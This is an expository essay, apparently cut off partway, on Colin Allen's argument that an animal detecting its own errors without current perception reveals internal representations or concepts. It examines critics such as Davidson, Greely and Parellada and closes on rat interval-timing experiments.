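# Detecting One's Own Errors Without Current Perception as Evidence of Internal Representation

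## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

A system detects an error when it registers that a response it made was wrong. The system can be a person, an animal or a machine, and it can show that it has detected the error through a correction, a report, a choice or a measurable internal signal. A typist who stops after "recieve" and goes back to fix it has detected an error, whether or not she could say what alerted her. Error detection interests philosophers of mind because it might reveal something about creatures that cannot describe their own thinking. The argument is that a creature needs something to compare its response with in order to notice a mistake, and if it cannot currently perceive that thing, it must represent it internally.

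Colin Allen, a philosopher of animal cognition, gave this reasoning a definite form in *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999). He asked whether anyone could have good evidence that an animal without language has concepts, and he proposed a test. Many psychologists and philosophers thought such evidence was impossible because human concepts and human language are so closely linked. Allen and Hauser (1991) had already used the notion of a concept as their example of mentalistic vocabulary in the study of animal behaviour.

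Skill at sorting things is not enough to pass it. Some ants carry their dead out of the nest, which protects the colony from infection, so in a sense they sort the dead from the living. But they go entirely by an acid that corpses give off, and they cannot tell a corpse from a live ant that carries the same acid. Nobody needs to credit them with a concept of death to explain this. Allen therefore asked for more, in three conditions that Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, sets out in full. An observer may reasonably credit an organism with a concept of X (a tree, say) when the organism

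1. systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs;
2. can detect some of its own discrimination errors between Xs and non-Xs; and
3. can learn to discriminate Xs from non-Xs better as a consequence of detecting those errors.

The word "some" means that an animal may miss most of its mistakes and still qualify. The phrase "as a consequence" makes the learning condition stricter, because the animal must learn from detecting its own mistakes. A pigeon that sorts pictures better each week because it gets grain after correct pecks does not meet this condition, since it relies on the grain to distinguish correct pecks from mistakes.

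Allen argues that for an organism to have these capacities, "it appears that there must be an internal standard of comparison", one that represents the organism's world independently of what it perceives at any given moment. Suppose perception led an animal to mistake a non-X for an X. If the animal had only that same perception to go on, it would have no reason to revise its judgment. Something else must supply the reason, and Allen takes this to be a representation detached from immediate perceptual information, which he thinks worthy of the name "concept".

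He does not claim that the three conditions define what having a concept is. They need be neither necessary nor sufficient for it, he writes, and he compares them to a victim's blood on a pair of socks, which gives good grounds for suspecting the owner of murder although murder does not consist in having bloody socks. (Parellada doubts that the comparison holds, and reads the conditions as sufficient ones.)

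Taken at face value, the comparison implies that error detection is good evidence of a concept only so far as systems without the concept seldom detect their errors, just as blood on socks is good evidence of murder because people who have murdered nobody seldom have a victim's blood on their socks. Evidence E favours a hypothesis H by the ratio P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), and nearly all the difficulty here lies in estimating P(E | not-H), the probability that a system without the concept would detect its errors. One device that catches its own mistakes without having any concept would not refute Allen, but a long list of simple ways to catch mistakes would leave his evidence weak. His abstract is bolder on this point than his conclusion. In the abstract he argues that error detection "can only be explained by" an internal representation of the right kind, which amounts to setting P(E | not-H)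 at zero. He also remarked that researchers had done little work on the second and third conditions, so in 1999 nobody could say how large that probability was.

### The vocabulary

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the term **representation**. It starts from the idea of an internal state that has content, or stands in for some part of the environment. For example, a driver's sense of how wide her car is stands in for the car's width when she judges a gap. Researchers differ on which states qualify. Some count any state that carries information about a thing as representing it, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. Others require information that bears on the system's goals, in a format that some later stage could read. Still others require that the state actually affects what the system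 does.

An argument about error needs more than information, because a state that only correlates with things cannot be wrong about them. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. She reaches left for an object on her right, yet her visual system carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's, because the flipped image still varies reliably with the world. Gärdenfors (1995), in *Cued and Detached Representations in Animal Cognition*, defines a representation as whatever adds information to sensory input, and this definition allows for error. When a bird sees an object as food, its brain adds the information that the bird can swallow it, which may be false.

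A **detached representation** is an internal state that stands for something in the world and that the system can use while it is not perceiving that thing. People rely on one when they find the light switch in their own dark kitchen. Gärdenfors contrasts detached representations with "cued" ones and defines detachment more strictly. He counts a representation as cued if something in a recent situation triggered it, even when the thing it represents is gone. Under this definition, a cat waiting at the hole a mouse has just run into would have only a cued representation of the mouse. His example of detachment is a chimpanzee that walks away from a termite hill, breaks off a twig, strips the leaves and comes back to fish for termites with it.

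The difference matters for Allen's argument because an animal that registers an error a second after making it is still responding to a situation that has barely ended. Such evidence could meet Allen's standard, which requires only independence from current perception, without meeting Gärdenfors's. Gärdenfors allows degrees of detachment, with no sharp line between them. Detachment is important either way. Brinck and Gärdenfors point out in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents* that an agent with both kinds of representation can represent what is absent from its surroundings as well as what those surroundings prompt.

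A cook salting soup illustrates the remaining terms. **Current perception** is the sensory input available at the moment she detects an error, such as the taste of the soup when she decides that she has added too little salt. An **internal standard** is a stored or internally generated item against which a response is compared, such as her memory of how the soup should taste. A recipe card on the counter would be an external standard. A **comparator** is a mechanism that computes the difference between a response and a standard, in this case whatever in her head registers the gap between the taste and the memory. **External feedback** is information from outside the system about whether its response was right, such as a guest asking for salt.

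### Three conclusions of different strength

When a system detects its own error, an observer might conclude only that it stores a reference value, a fixed quantity or pattern used for comparison. A stronger conclusion might be that the system holds a detached representation of the world. Allen makes the still stronger claim that it has a concept.

A thermostat has a standard to compare readings against, but no internal stand-in for the room's temperature. UC Davis' *Thermostats & Setpoints* explains that the set point is the temperature at which somebody has set the thermostat. If the set point is 20 degrees and the sensor reads 17, the device computes a shortfall of three degrees and turns on the heating. So it has a stored value, a comparator and a correction. In the loosest sense the 20 represents something, since it carries information about where somebody last left the dial, but it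 does not stand for the temperature of the room. If the wire to the sensor is cut, the thermostat still has its 20 but nothing to compare it to. The owner, by contrast, can work out while away on holiday that the house must be getting cold.

The thermostat also falls short because the difference it computes is a fact about the room, which is too cold, and not a mistake by the thermostat. If the sensor is mounted above a hot radiator, it may read 25 while the rest of the room freezes. The heating control will then go wrong, and nothing in the device will register the error. An ordinary thermostat therefore fails Allen's second condition and is not a counterexample to his argument. It does rule out a careless version of his inference, which concludes that a system represents the world merely because it compares things with a stored standard.

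We can add a second sensor across the room, with a circuit that flags disagreements between the two sensors and recalibrates the one above the radiator. The device then sorts cold rooms from warm ones, detects some of its own misreadings and sorts better afterwards, so it arguably meets all three conditions. Yet it would be odd to credit it with a concept of cold. It catches its mistakes by a simple method, comparing one current reading with another, which relies on additional perception.

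A detached representation need not be a concept. A woman who remembers that she left her keys in the blue coat has a detached representation of one particular fact. A concept, in Allen's sense, represents a category and involves more than the perceptual cues used to recognise its members. Someone with the concept of a tree can accept a bare winter trunk as a tree and reject a convincing plastic palm. Many philosophers require more, such as the ability to combine the concept freely with others. An experiment could therefore prove that an animal stores one specific target and checks its performance against it without settling whether the animal has concepts.

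### Without feedback, and without perception

Detecting an error without external feedback is easy to confuse with detecting it without currently perceiving one's response or the thing one was responding to. A cook who tastes her soup and notices that something is wrong has had no feedback from anyone, but she is perceiving the soup. If a guest phones the next morning to complain, she gets feedback when the soup is no longer there. If she realises on the bus that the jar she reached for held sugar instead of salt, she detects her error without feedback or any current perception of the soup or the jar.

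Only the case on the bus comes close to what Allen's conclusion requires. An experimenter who withholds rewards and corrections has excluded feedback but may not have excluded current perception. A walker who mistakes a tree stump for a dog, then steps closer and sees a stump, has corrected himself without help, but he did so by looking again. He had to remember his first judgment long enough to notice that the new one contradicted it. That memory is a stored item, but it records his own response and need not be a standard for what dogs are.

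A system that perceives its own response may still need an internal standard to detect an error, but it does not need one if it can also perceive the correct answer. A typist copying a printed page can find her mistakes by comparing the screen with the page. A typist writing from memory can see only what she typed, so she has to rely on her own knowledge of the spelling to recognize a mistake.

These distinctions can be hard to apply in the field, as vervet monkeys show. Vervets give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and their companions respond by climbing a tree, hiding in the bushes or standing up to search the grass. Young vervets make mistakes and get better over time. Parellada thinks they correct their calls in light of earlier errors and without new perceptual stimuli, as Allen's conditions require. The improvement alone does not establish this, because a young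 monkey that calls at a harmless bird may look again or see that no adult has taken cover, and either observation would be enough for it to learn something.

### What each kind of evidence could settle

Philosophical argument can settle what the conclusion means and whether it follows from the premises, but not which creatures satisfy them. Parellada helpfully distinguishes the empirical question of whether an animal detects its own discrimination errors from the conceptual proposal that we should attribute a concept to an animal that does. Observation alone could not establish that proposal.

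Behavioural experiments can show that error detection happens and, with careful design, that it happens when feedback and perception are both missing. The mechanism is harder to identify. In *Animal Metacognition*, a review of research on whether animals monitor their own uncertainty, Smith, Beran and colleagues accept that low-level associative learning could create the appearance of monitoring in some of the tests. Another simple mechanism is **response conflict**, the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses, as when a hand hovers between two light switches. This conflict can signal an error without any stored correct answer. A third is a **confidence signal**, an internal quantity that tracks how likely a response is to be correct, like the uneasy feeling after guessing an exam answer.

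Brain recordings add evidence about timing. A signal that follows an error before any feedback could have arrived cannot be a reaction to feedback. Recordings can also show that information about the correct response is present somewhere in the brain, but the brain may not use that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, a 2026 paper on studying the internals of neural networks, gives an example from human vision.

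According to the 2026 paper, researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object.

An **intervention**, a direct change to an internal state, can test whether an animal uses that state. Baker and colleagues cite experiments on the motion-sensitive area MT in monkeys, where altering activity changes the animals' judgements about the direction of moving dots. If changing a stored target made an animal treat its formerly correct responses as errors, that would be strong evidence that the animal uses the target as its standard. It might still be unclear what the target represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the strike at prey, but they still disagree over whether its activity represents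 food or just small moving objects.

Such tests can be most thorough in artificial neural networks, because researchers can read and alter every internal state. They can train a **probe**, a simple classifier that reads a property from the network's activations, and then remove or change what the probe found to see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. A network that caught its own errors with no detached standard inside would prove that a system can do without one, but finding out whether rats and people do would still require studying them.

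## The philosophical argument and its critics

Allen's argument grew out of an earlier dispute about pigeons. In 1976 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and two colleagues showed pigeons photographs and trained them to peck differently depending on whether a picture contained a tree. The birds could recognize distant trees and parts of trees, and could tell trees from celery or a vine climbing a wall. The experimenters could find no simple visual feature that all the tree pictures shared. Many readers concluded that pigeons have the concept of a tree. The paper's title, *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, encouraged this conclusion, although the paper never defined "concept".

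Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, thought this conclusion premature. Someone could learn to pick distributors out of a heap of car parts by shape alone without having the concept of a distributor, the part that sends current to each of an engine's spark plugs in turn. Once she learns what distributors do, she can accept an oddly shaped one and reject a look-alike that does a different job. Allen and Hauser describe this as the difference between recognising an X and recognising something *as* an X. A creature can recognise Xs by any property that happens to accompany them, but to recognise something as an X, it needs a representation of Xs separate from the features it uses to spot them.

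Ants that carry corpses out of the nest respond to oleic acid, which in an ordinary nest is a reliable sign of death. They therefore recognise their dead, but not as dead, since they will also carry out a live nestmate daubed with the acid.

An ant that recognizes death only by oleic acid could never discover that the acid is a misleading sign, because it has no other way of recognizing death. People once took a missing pulse to mean that someone had died, but after cardiopulmonary resuscitation was introduced, they treated it as evidence of death rather than proof. To make this change while keeping the same category, a person must distinguish the category from the sign. Allen and Hauser therefore looked for animals that change what they count as evidence.

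### Two thought experiments about death

One experiment Allen and Hauser proposed involved vervet monkeys. A vervet mother recognises her own infant's distress call, and other females who hear it look towards her. The experimenters would record an infant's call and play it from a hidden speaker after the infant had died. If the mother looked towards the speaker as she always had, they would learn nothing. If she became agitated and searched, she might think the infant was nearby, or she might know it was dead and be startled by the call. If she carried on with what she was doing, the result would be the most informative of the three, because a mother who thought her infant was only missing ought to search for it, and young vervets rarely leave the group for more than an hour or two.

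The recording is the same before and after the infant's death, so a change in the mother's response cannot come from the sound itself. It could still come from other things she perceives, such as the infant's absence. Allen and Hauser also concede that a lack of response is hard to interpret, since she may have been busy or failed to hear. They assumed, based on Hauser's unpublished data, that her response would disappear too quickly for gradual unlearning to explain the change.

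The playback would test for a representation that goes beyond the present stimulus, but only Allen and Hauser's other proposal involves a mistake by the animals being tested. Experimenters would give an animal a drug that makes it unconscious and depresses its vital signs, so that its companions react as if it were dead. Some time after it wakes up, they would drug it again, and then drug a different animal. If the companions reacted the same way every time, they would seem not to distinguish death from its outward signs. If they changed their reaction to both drugged animals but still reacted normally to one they had seen killed, Allen and Hauser would count this as the strongest evidence for a concept. They ran neither experiment and acknowledge serious ethical obstacles to both.

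The drug experiment comes close to Allen's later conditions, because the companions misclassify a drugged animal as dead, discover the error, and may classify better afterwards. However, they discover it by seeing the animal get up, so the correction comes from perception. Ordinary learning could explain much of the rest, since the companions will stop reacting to a limp body as dead if it keeps waking up. The control with a witnessed killing makes this explanation harder to sustain, although an animal might learn to respond to limpness only after an attack. The experiment could therefore show that the animals use signs flexibly without showing that they have a detached standard.

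### The argument step by step

In 1999 Allen moved the emphasis from changing the evidence to detecting one's own errors. He gives the reasoning in a few sentences, which can be spelled out in five steps:

1. To detect that it has misclassified something, an organism must compare its classification with something else.
2. The other term of the comparison is not its current percept of the thing, since that percept produced the mistake.
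3. So the other term is something that the organism has stored or generates internally.
4. This internal standard represents the organism's world independently of what it perceives at the moment.
5. A representation of this kind deserves to be called a concept.

Step 3 follows from the two before it. The others need support, and each has a rival.

A creature could catch some of its errors without comparing its responses to a standard, by relying on a signal that tends to accompany errors. If its hesitant responses are wrong more often than its quick ones, it can improve by revising the hesitant ones. Two incompatible responses that are active at once could provide a similar warning. Detection may therefore not require a comparison, although this seems a truism because a mismatch needs two things to match. A defender of Allen might call these cases comparisons too. But the creature would then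 be comparing its response with another response or a typical response time, and it would no longer follow that it stores anything about trees or eagles.

Step 2 is sound for the percept that caused the mistake, but the animal keeps perceiving afterwards. It may move closer, or the bird it is watching may bank and show its tail. Even if the animal never looks again, its brain may still be processing information that reached its eyes before it responded. In *Nonconceptual Metacognition*, the philosopher Nathaniel Greely (2023) cites pigs that back away from a mistaken choice as an example of error detection. But a pig that has started towards one option may well see it better than when it set out, so its change of mind need not involve a stored standard.

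An experimenter can rule out a second look by removing the object before the animal corrects itself. But the animal may still have a lingering memory of the object and may, in effect, inspect that instead. This memory would be independent of current perception, but it would be a record of one particular bird. Allen needs the animal to have stored information about what eagles in general are like.

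An internal standard might also fail to represent the world. When a shopper mistypes her card number, a website can often reject it before contacting the bank. The card issuer chooses the last digit so that a weighted sum of all the digits is a multiple of ten, and any single wrong digit breaks the pattern. The website detects the error with a stored rule that does not depend on what she typed, but the rule contains no information about her particular card. An animal could similarly store only a set value, as a thermostat does, and correct itself whenever a response fell outside the permitted range. There would be a stronger case that the standard represents the world if it changed when the animal learned something new and the animal also used it for purposes other than checking for errors.

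Greely argues that even if an animal consults a stored representation of eagles when no eagle is in sight, Allen's conditions show at most that the animal has representations. An animal that detects its error has represented a thing first wrongly and then correctly, and neither state need have the structure of a conceptual thought. Greely's test for that structure is the **generality constraint** of the British philosopher Gareth Evans, which says that someone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. For example, a child who can think that the dog is wet and that the cat is asleep can also think that the cat is wet. **Nonconceptual content** represents things without allowing this free recombination. An animal might register that there is something to eat over there without being able to separate the food from the place or from the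 act of eating.

Greely instead treats success on transfer tasks as evidence of concepts. If an animal has learned to match red things with red things, and then matches squares with squares without further training, it has some grasp of matching in general. Detecting an error does not require that kind of general grasp.

This dispute is partly about a word, and Greely accepts that readers who find Evans's standard too demanding can treat it as a convenient marker. But Allen's and Greely's standards would classify animals differently. A vervet that could use its representation of eagles only to cancel mistaken alarms would meet Allen's standard but not Greely's. In 1991, Allen and Hauser had required an animal with a concept to gather information through various kinds of perceptual input and use it in a range of situations. Allen's three conditions of 1999 omit this requirement, and if he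 restored it, he and Greely would have less to disagree about.

### The vervet and the pigeon

A young vervet might see a pigeon overhead, give the eagle alarm, and stop after a few calls. It seems to have corrected itself, but it could have done so in several ways, and an observer might not be able to tell which.

A monkey that mistakes a pigeon for an eagle may stop calling because the bird comes out of the glare and the monkey looks again and sees a pigeon. This requires only a clearer view and the ability to tell pigeons from eagles, which the monkey was already using when it made the mistake. Such a correction does not support Allen's argument, because the monkey can perceive the bird throughout.

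The young monkey may instead have noticed that the adults glance up, see a pigeon and go on feeding. It could learn from this external feedback to call at fewer pigeons without ever working out for itself that it was wrong. It would then satisfy the first of Allen's conditions but not the other two.

The third possibility is that the young monkey relied on memory alone. The pigeon disappears behind the canopy, and no adult is within sight or earshot. The monkey recalls the bird's small head and quick wingbeats, recognizes that eagles are not like that, and stops calling. Only this version supports Allen. Because the monkey has no new view of the bird and no hint from anyone else, it must have detected its error from internal information, which in this scenario includes stored knowledge of eagles.

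A monkey might stop calling just because the bird has gone. A field experimenter could check this by timing how long young vervets go on calling after a pigeon disappears and after an eagle disappears. If they stopped sooner for pigeons, that would be some evidence that they had detected their error, although the eagle might just have frightened them more. The evidence would be stronger if monkeys that had only ever seen pigeons disappear in this way learned to ignore pigeons. Even then, the experimenter would have to rule out habituation, the tendency of animals to stop reacting to anything that appears repeatedly without consequence, which doesn't require detecting errors.

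A example with invented numbers illustrates how much these precautions matter. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a young monkey has a stored standard for eagles. After calling at a pigeon, a monkey with a standard would stop promptly nine times in ten. A monkey without one would stop promptly eight times in ten, because it can look again or watch the adults. Seeing the monkey stop promptly would then raise the observer's confidence that it has a standard only to about 53 per cent. If the experimenter blocked the other routes, so that a monkey without a standard would stop promptly only one time in ten, the same observation would raise that confidence to 90 per cent.

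Parellada's claim that vervets meet Allen's conditions rests partly on the improvement of young callers, but second looks, feedback from adults or maturation could explain that improvement. He also reports that vervets gradually stop paying attention to an individual that keeps raising false alarms, which shows at most that monkeys keep track of another's errors. Parellada writes that we may speak of animal concepts only if earlier errors alone can explain the correction, without any additional perceptual element. By that standard, the observations he reports establish that vervets discriminate between predators, but not whether they detect their own errors or learn from detecting them.

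### Davidson on being wrong and knowing it

Even a perfect vervet experiment would not have persuaded the American philosopher Donald Davidson that animals have beliefs or concepts. He accepted that animals discriminate between things and can learn from their mistakes, but he held that a believer must grasp the difference between a true belief and a false one.

In a passage from 1982 that Parellada quotes, Davidson imagines believing that he has a coin in his pocket. He reaches in, finds no coin and is surprised. Davidson argues that his surprise involves coming to believe that his former belief was false, and so he has the idea of a reality that does not depend on what he believes. To have that idea is to have the concept of belief. He thinks only creatures with language can have this concept, because people acquire the notion of objective truth by talking to one another about the world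 and comparing what they believe. He concludes that animals without language have no beliefs.

Davidson's argument sets a much higher standard for detecting an error than Allen does, and it is easiest to resist at the point where he reaches into his pocket for a coin and finds none. He does not find what he expected, and he also thinks that he was wrong. An animal might have the failed expectation without the thought that it was wrong. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example that Davidson took from Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves up a maple, and the dog stands barking at the oak. If the dog then caught the cat's scent at the maple and ran over to it, it would have corrected a mistake about where the cat was, and it could have done so by thinking about cats and trees, without thinking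 about its own beliefs.

Experiments on looking time suggest that monkeys do at least the first of these things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2016 edition) describes a study in which rhesus monkeys watched researchers place two eggplants behind a screen, one after the other. When the researchers lifted the screen, the monkeys looked longer if there was only one eggplant than if there were two. Something in them had kept count of objects they could no longer see. Davidson could reply that the monkeys were merely startled, and that real surprise requires the thought that one was wrong. He would then still have to explain why having a belief requires the capacity for surprise in this richer sense.

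The 2016 entry groups the replies to Davidson and like-minded philosophers into three kinds. Some, including Allen and Hauser, deny that concepts require language. Others deny that beliefs require concepts, since a belief might have nonconceptual content. A third group holds that an animal such as a dog has beliefs if attributing them to it helps us predict its behaviour. This last reply doesn't help Allen much, because he wants error detection to show that the animal really has an internal representation.

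Another of Davidson's arguments concerns the content of beliefs. To believe that the cat is in the tree, he thought, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and have roots, and we cannot tell which of these it has. One reply, in the encyclopedia's current entry, is that the same difficulty arises when we attribute beliefs to other people, and that controlled experiments can reveal a good deal about how an animal understands its surroundings. The dog may think of the cat as something to chase, and of the tree in terms of what it can do there.

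Davidson's requirement would also count against attributing beliefs to people with linguistic impairments, which Parellada considers implausible. Similarly, deaf children who grow up without access to language at home typically have slower cognitive development, Greely writes, but there is no evidence that they lack concepts altogether.

None of this shows that Allen is right. Davidson could accept that a vervet has an internal standard and uses it to cancel a mistaken alarm, and still refuse to call the standard a concept. Parellada points to evidence that would keep the two views distinct. Vervet mothers keep warning their young about a predator the young have clearly seen, which suggests that the mothers do not track what others know. So if vervets detect their own errors, they may do so without any idea of belief. This inference is a little loose, because an animal might have some sense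 of its own error without considering what others think.

### Evidence or definition

Allen describes his proposal as an empirical approach in his subtitle, which Parellada thinks is inaccurate. Parellada argues that observation can establish whether vervets meet the three conditions, but not that we should credit them with concepts if they do. For the same reason, he resists the suggestion that animal research has refuted Davidson. He sees Davidson and Allen as offering competing ways of describing the same animals, and thinks observations can make one more attractive without proving the other false.

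This is also why Parellada rejects Allen's comparison with blood on a suspect's socks. We can ask how well the blood indicates murder because we know what murder is before the detective finds the socks, but we have no prior understanding of what an animal concept would be. In his view, Allen's conditions help give the notion a sense, so they cannot serve as a clue to something we had already identified in another way.

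He is right that Allen needs a linking claim that no field study of animals can supply, but evidence from people can still bear on it. We can find out whether a person has the concept of a distributor, independently of whether she detects her errors, by asking her what distributors do. We can then test whether people who lack the concept detect their errors less often than people who have it.

Allen's 1999 conditions for having a concept may be weaker than the standard he and Hauser set in 1991. The woman in their 1991 example sorts car parts by shape and has no idea what they are for. She might drop a part into the distributor box, close the lid, and remember a moment later that it had too few terminals. If she then takes more care with terminals, she has discriminated between distributors and other parts, detected one of her errors with the part out of sight, and sorted better as a result.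 She would meet all of the 1999 conditions, yet by the 1991 standard she does not have the concept of a distributor. Allen could say that she has a different concept, that of a distributor-shaped thing. That may be true, but it is much less than the representation abstracted from perceptual features that he and Hauser were looking for.

Her case also suggests that the argument is strongest as evidence that an internal standard exists. She could not have caught her mistake without some stored knowledge of what distributors look like, but catching it does not show that her standard goes beyond appearances.

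### Other accounts of error and representation

Several other philosophers and scientists have connected error with representation, and they disagree with Allen at different points in the argument. Mark Bickhard, an American theorist of psychology, asks what an animal could compare its representation with. An outside observer who sees a frog mistake a pebble for a fly can tell that the frog is wrong, but the frog has access to the pebble only through its representation of it. Bickhard argues that a theory of representation must explain how the system itself could detect its errors, and that theories that treat representations as inner copies of outer things, or codes for them, cannot do so.

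Bickhard proposes instead that to represent something is to anticipate what would happen if one acted on it. A frog that takes a speck for a fly anticipates what will follow a flick of the tongue. If it gets a pebble, what follows is different, and the frog can compare the outcome with what it anticipated. Bickhard agrees with Allen that detecting an error requires a comparison, but in his account one of the things compared is the sensed outcome of an action, so the frog finds its mistake through new perception. The anticipation is independent of current perception only in the sense that it concerns something that has not happened yet.

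The French philosopher Joëlle Proust asks how an animal could come to treat things as existing independently of itself. She argues that it must be able to re-identify a thing at different places and times. To do this, it must find spatial features that stay constant across the senses, which requires the ability to recalibrate the senses against one another. A cat that hears a rustle on its left and sees the mouse slightly to the right has conflicting information about a single animal, and it can correct one sense using the other. Allen takes error correction as a sign that an animal already has a detached representation. Proust's view is closer to the reverse, that correcting one sense by another helps make objective representation possible. This kind of correction can rely entirely on current perception, like that of the thermostat with two sensors, so it cannot by itself show that an animal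 has a stored standard.

In later work, Proust turned to the feelings people have about their own thinking, such as the feeling that a name is on the tip of one's tongue. As Greely describes her view, these feelings are nonconceptual. They respond to cues such as reaction time and do not draw directly on the memory the person is trying to retrieve. If something similar holds for the feeling of having made a mistake, a creature could sense that it was wrong without consulting the right answer.

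Under Gärdenfors's stricter definition of detachment, even the vervet that relies on memory alone has only a cued representation of eagles, because a bird had just flown over. To show a detached representation, the vervet would need to think about eagles when nothing in its recent situation had prompted it to. It might do so by choosing a sleeping place with good cover on a day when no bird had appeared.

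In 2007, the German philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels proposed requirements for possessing a concept, none of which involves error. They hold that an animal has the concept of green only if its response depends on more than the green stimulus and it represents green as belonging to a dimension, colour. Their main example is Alex, a grey parrot that the biologist Irene Pepperberg trained to answer questions. Alex could give the same object's colour when asked about colour and its shape when asked about shape. He could also compare objects. When Pepperberg showed him a red block and a red key and asked "What's same?", he answered "color", according to the encyclopedia's 2016 entry.

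A subject could pass Allen and Hauser's test without passing Allen's, or the reverse. Alex could have answered every question correctly without noticing a mistake. The woman with the car parts noticed hers, but nothing in the example shows that she classifies parts by dimension. Since Alex had the object in front of him while he answered, his success reveals little about whether he could represent it in its absence. It does show that the object alone did not determine his response, which is an important part of what Allen and Hauser meant by independence from perceptual information.

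In *An Error-Theory of Consciousness* (1994), the computer scientist Don Perlis argues that the function of consciousness is to let an agent note and correct its own errors. To do this, the agent must be able to treat its picture of the world as a picture that may be wrong, rather than as the world itself. Perlis compares this to quotation, which lets us mention the word "Joe" as well as use it to talk about Joe. Similarly, someone who realises that a ball only looked blue because of the lighting makes her earlier belief an object of thought and forms another belief, that the ball is white. She needs a representation of each belief and a model of herself as the one who holds them.

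This resembles Davidson's demand that a believer recognise her beliefs as beliefs, except that Perlis does not require language and thinks a raccoon can do it. When a raccoon climbs out of a lake with water in its eyes, it rubs them, and according to Perlis it does not mistake its watery view for a watery world for long. But a raccoon might rub its eyes merely because they feel wet. Many cars start their wipers when a sensor detects rain on the windscreen, and nobody supposes that the car has distinguished a blurred view from a blurred road. To support Perlis's view, the raccoon would have to do something that wet eyes alone do not explain, such as waiting for its sight to clear before making a jump that looked safe through the blur.

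Perlis may also be asking for more than the task requires. An animal that compares what it sees with what it remembers does have to tell the two apart, or it would mistake a remembered eagle for one overhead. Greely calls the ability to tell perception from memory and imagination **reality testing**. He argues that rats and mice have it although they have no concepts of mental states, and he explains it by the way sensations change when an animal moves. When the animal turns its head, a real eagle shifts across its visual field, but a remembered or imagined one does not. If he is right, an animal could keep a stored standard separate from the scene in front of it without representing itself as having beliefs.

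## Experiments in which rats and people judge their own timing

A young vervet that has mistaken a pigeon for an eagle can often look again, but someone who has tried to hold down a button for exactly three seconds cannot observe the interval again after letting go. Nothing around her lasts three seconds, so she has nothing to compare it with. She felt herself press and let go, which gives her some perceptual information about her response but none about the target. If she thinks she held on too long, she must be relying on something she has stored or can generate.

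Timing errors also have a size and a direction, since a person can be early or late by any amount. *Asymmetrical monitoring of subjective asynchronies* explains that most research on how people monitor their own performance has instead used answers that are simply right or wrong. The size and direction are useful here because someone might realize from a vague feeling of unease that she had made a mistake, but she could not know from that feeling that she had let go half a second too late.

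### Rats that choose a port after timing a lever press

Kononowicz, van Wassenhove and Doyère (2022), in *Rodents monitor their error in self-generated duration on a single trial basis*, trained 16 male rats to produce an interval of at least 3.2 seconds. Eight rats, the hold group, had to hold a lever down for that long, and the other eight, the press group, had to press it twice, at least 3.2 seconds apart. The target started at 0.4 seconds and was lengthened in steps. If a rat finished too early, the lever retracted and the rat got no reward. If it overshot its own average by more than two standard deviations, it heard a tone and also got no reward. The rats learned to aim slightly beyond 3.2 seconds, and those with more variable timing aimed further beyond it.

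The experimenters then divided each rat's rewarded productions into two kinds, using a border set for that rat. Productions between 3.2 seconds and the border earned two pellets at one food port, and longer ones earned one pellet at the other. The wrong port gave nothing. For 36 sessions, only one port, chosen at random, lit up after each production, and the rat went there and found food or did not. In the 40 test sessions that followed, both ports lit up on a fifth of the trials and the rat had to choose. The lights showed that its production had been in the rewarded range, but not which side of the border it was on.

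Over 21,129 of these test trials, every rat chose the correct port more than half the time. The press group chose correctly on about 64 per cent of trials and the hold group on about 58 per cent. Rats were more likely to go to the one-pellet port after longer productions. Two rats in the hold group did only marginally better than chance, and the experimenters left them out of the trial-by-trial analyses.

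The experimenters aimed to set the border so that about one rewarded production in three fell on the near side, which would make the two ports yield the same amount of food overall. A rat that always went to the one-pellet port would then be right about two-thirds of the time. Kononowicz and colleagues write that a rat that stuck to one port would score 50 per cent, which is true if near and far productions carry equal weight in the score regardless of their numbers. The rats' choices also shifted with the length of what they had just produced. This is better evidence than the percentages, since a fixed preference for one port could not cause it.

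Two other observations support it. On trials with a single lit port, the rats got there faster when their production meant that food was due, so they seem to have had some idea of its length before they had any choice to make. The length of the current production also still predicted the rats' choices when the experimenters included recent rewards in the analysis, although recent rewards influenced the choices too. This check was needed because a rat's productions drift during a session, so a rat in a run of long ones will have been finding its food at the one-pellet port and might simply return there.

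The experimenters also claimed that the rats used their errors to correct the next production, but this claim is much weaker. They picked out runs of three trials in which the first two had earned two pellets. When the second production was longer than the first by more than usual, the third tended to be shorter than the second. Independent random numbers also produce this pattern, which the experimenters expected only from rats that monitored their errors. If your second roll of a die is higher than your first, it is probably a high roll, and your third will probably be lower. For independent draws x₁, x₂ and x₃ with the same variance σ², the covariance of x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂ is −σ², which gives a slope of −0.5 when one difference is used to predict the other. The rats' slope was −0.36. Independent random variation does not explain why rats that showed the pattern more strongly also chose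 ports more accurately, but that is a correlation across 14 animals.

Espinosa-Villafranca, García-Rangel and colleagues (2025) studied corrections in rats that had to wait a minimum time before responding (*Error Correction Dynamics in Rats’ Waiting Behaviors*). The rats often corrected themselves after a success followed by a premature response, but after two failures in a row they tended to keep responding too early. Not every rat made corrections. The rats could tell how each attempt had gone by whether they got a reward, so their corrections do not show that they detected their errors on their own.

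### How a clock could catch its own mistake

It is not obvious how a rat could know that it had held the lever too long. Suppose it lets go when its internal clock reaches 3.7 seconds. If the clock runs slow, the rat might hold the lever for 4.3 seconds, but the clock will still read 3.7 when it lets go, as it does on every other trial. A rat with only this clock would judge all its presses equally accurate. Allen raised the same difficulty about perception, that whatever caused the mistake cannot reveal it. The rat could notice only error that arose after the clock reached 3.7, for example if it was slow to lift its paw.

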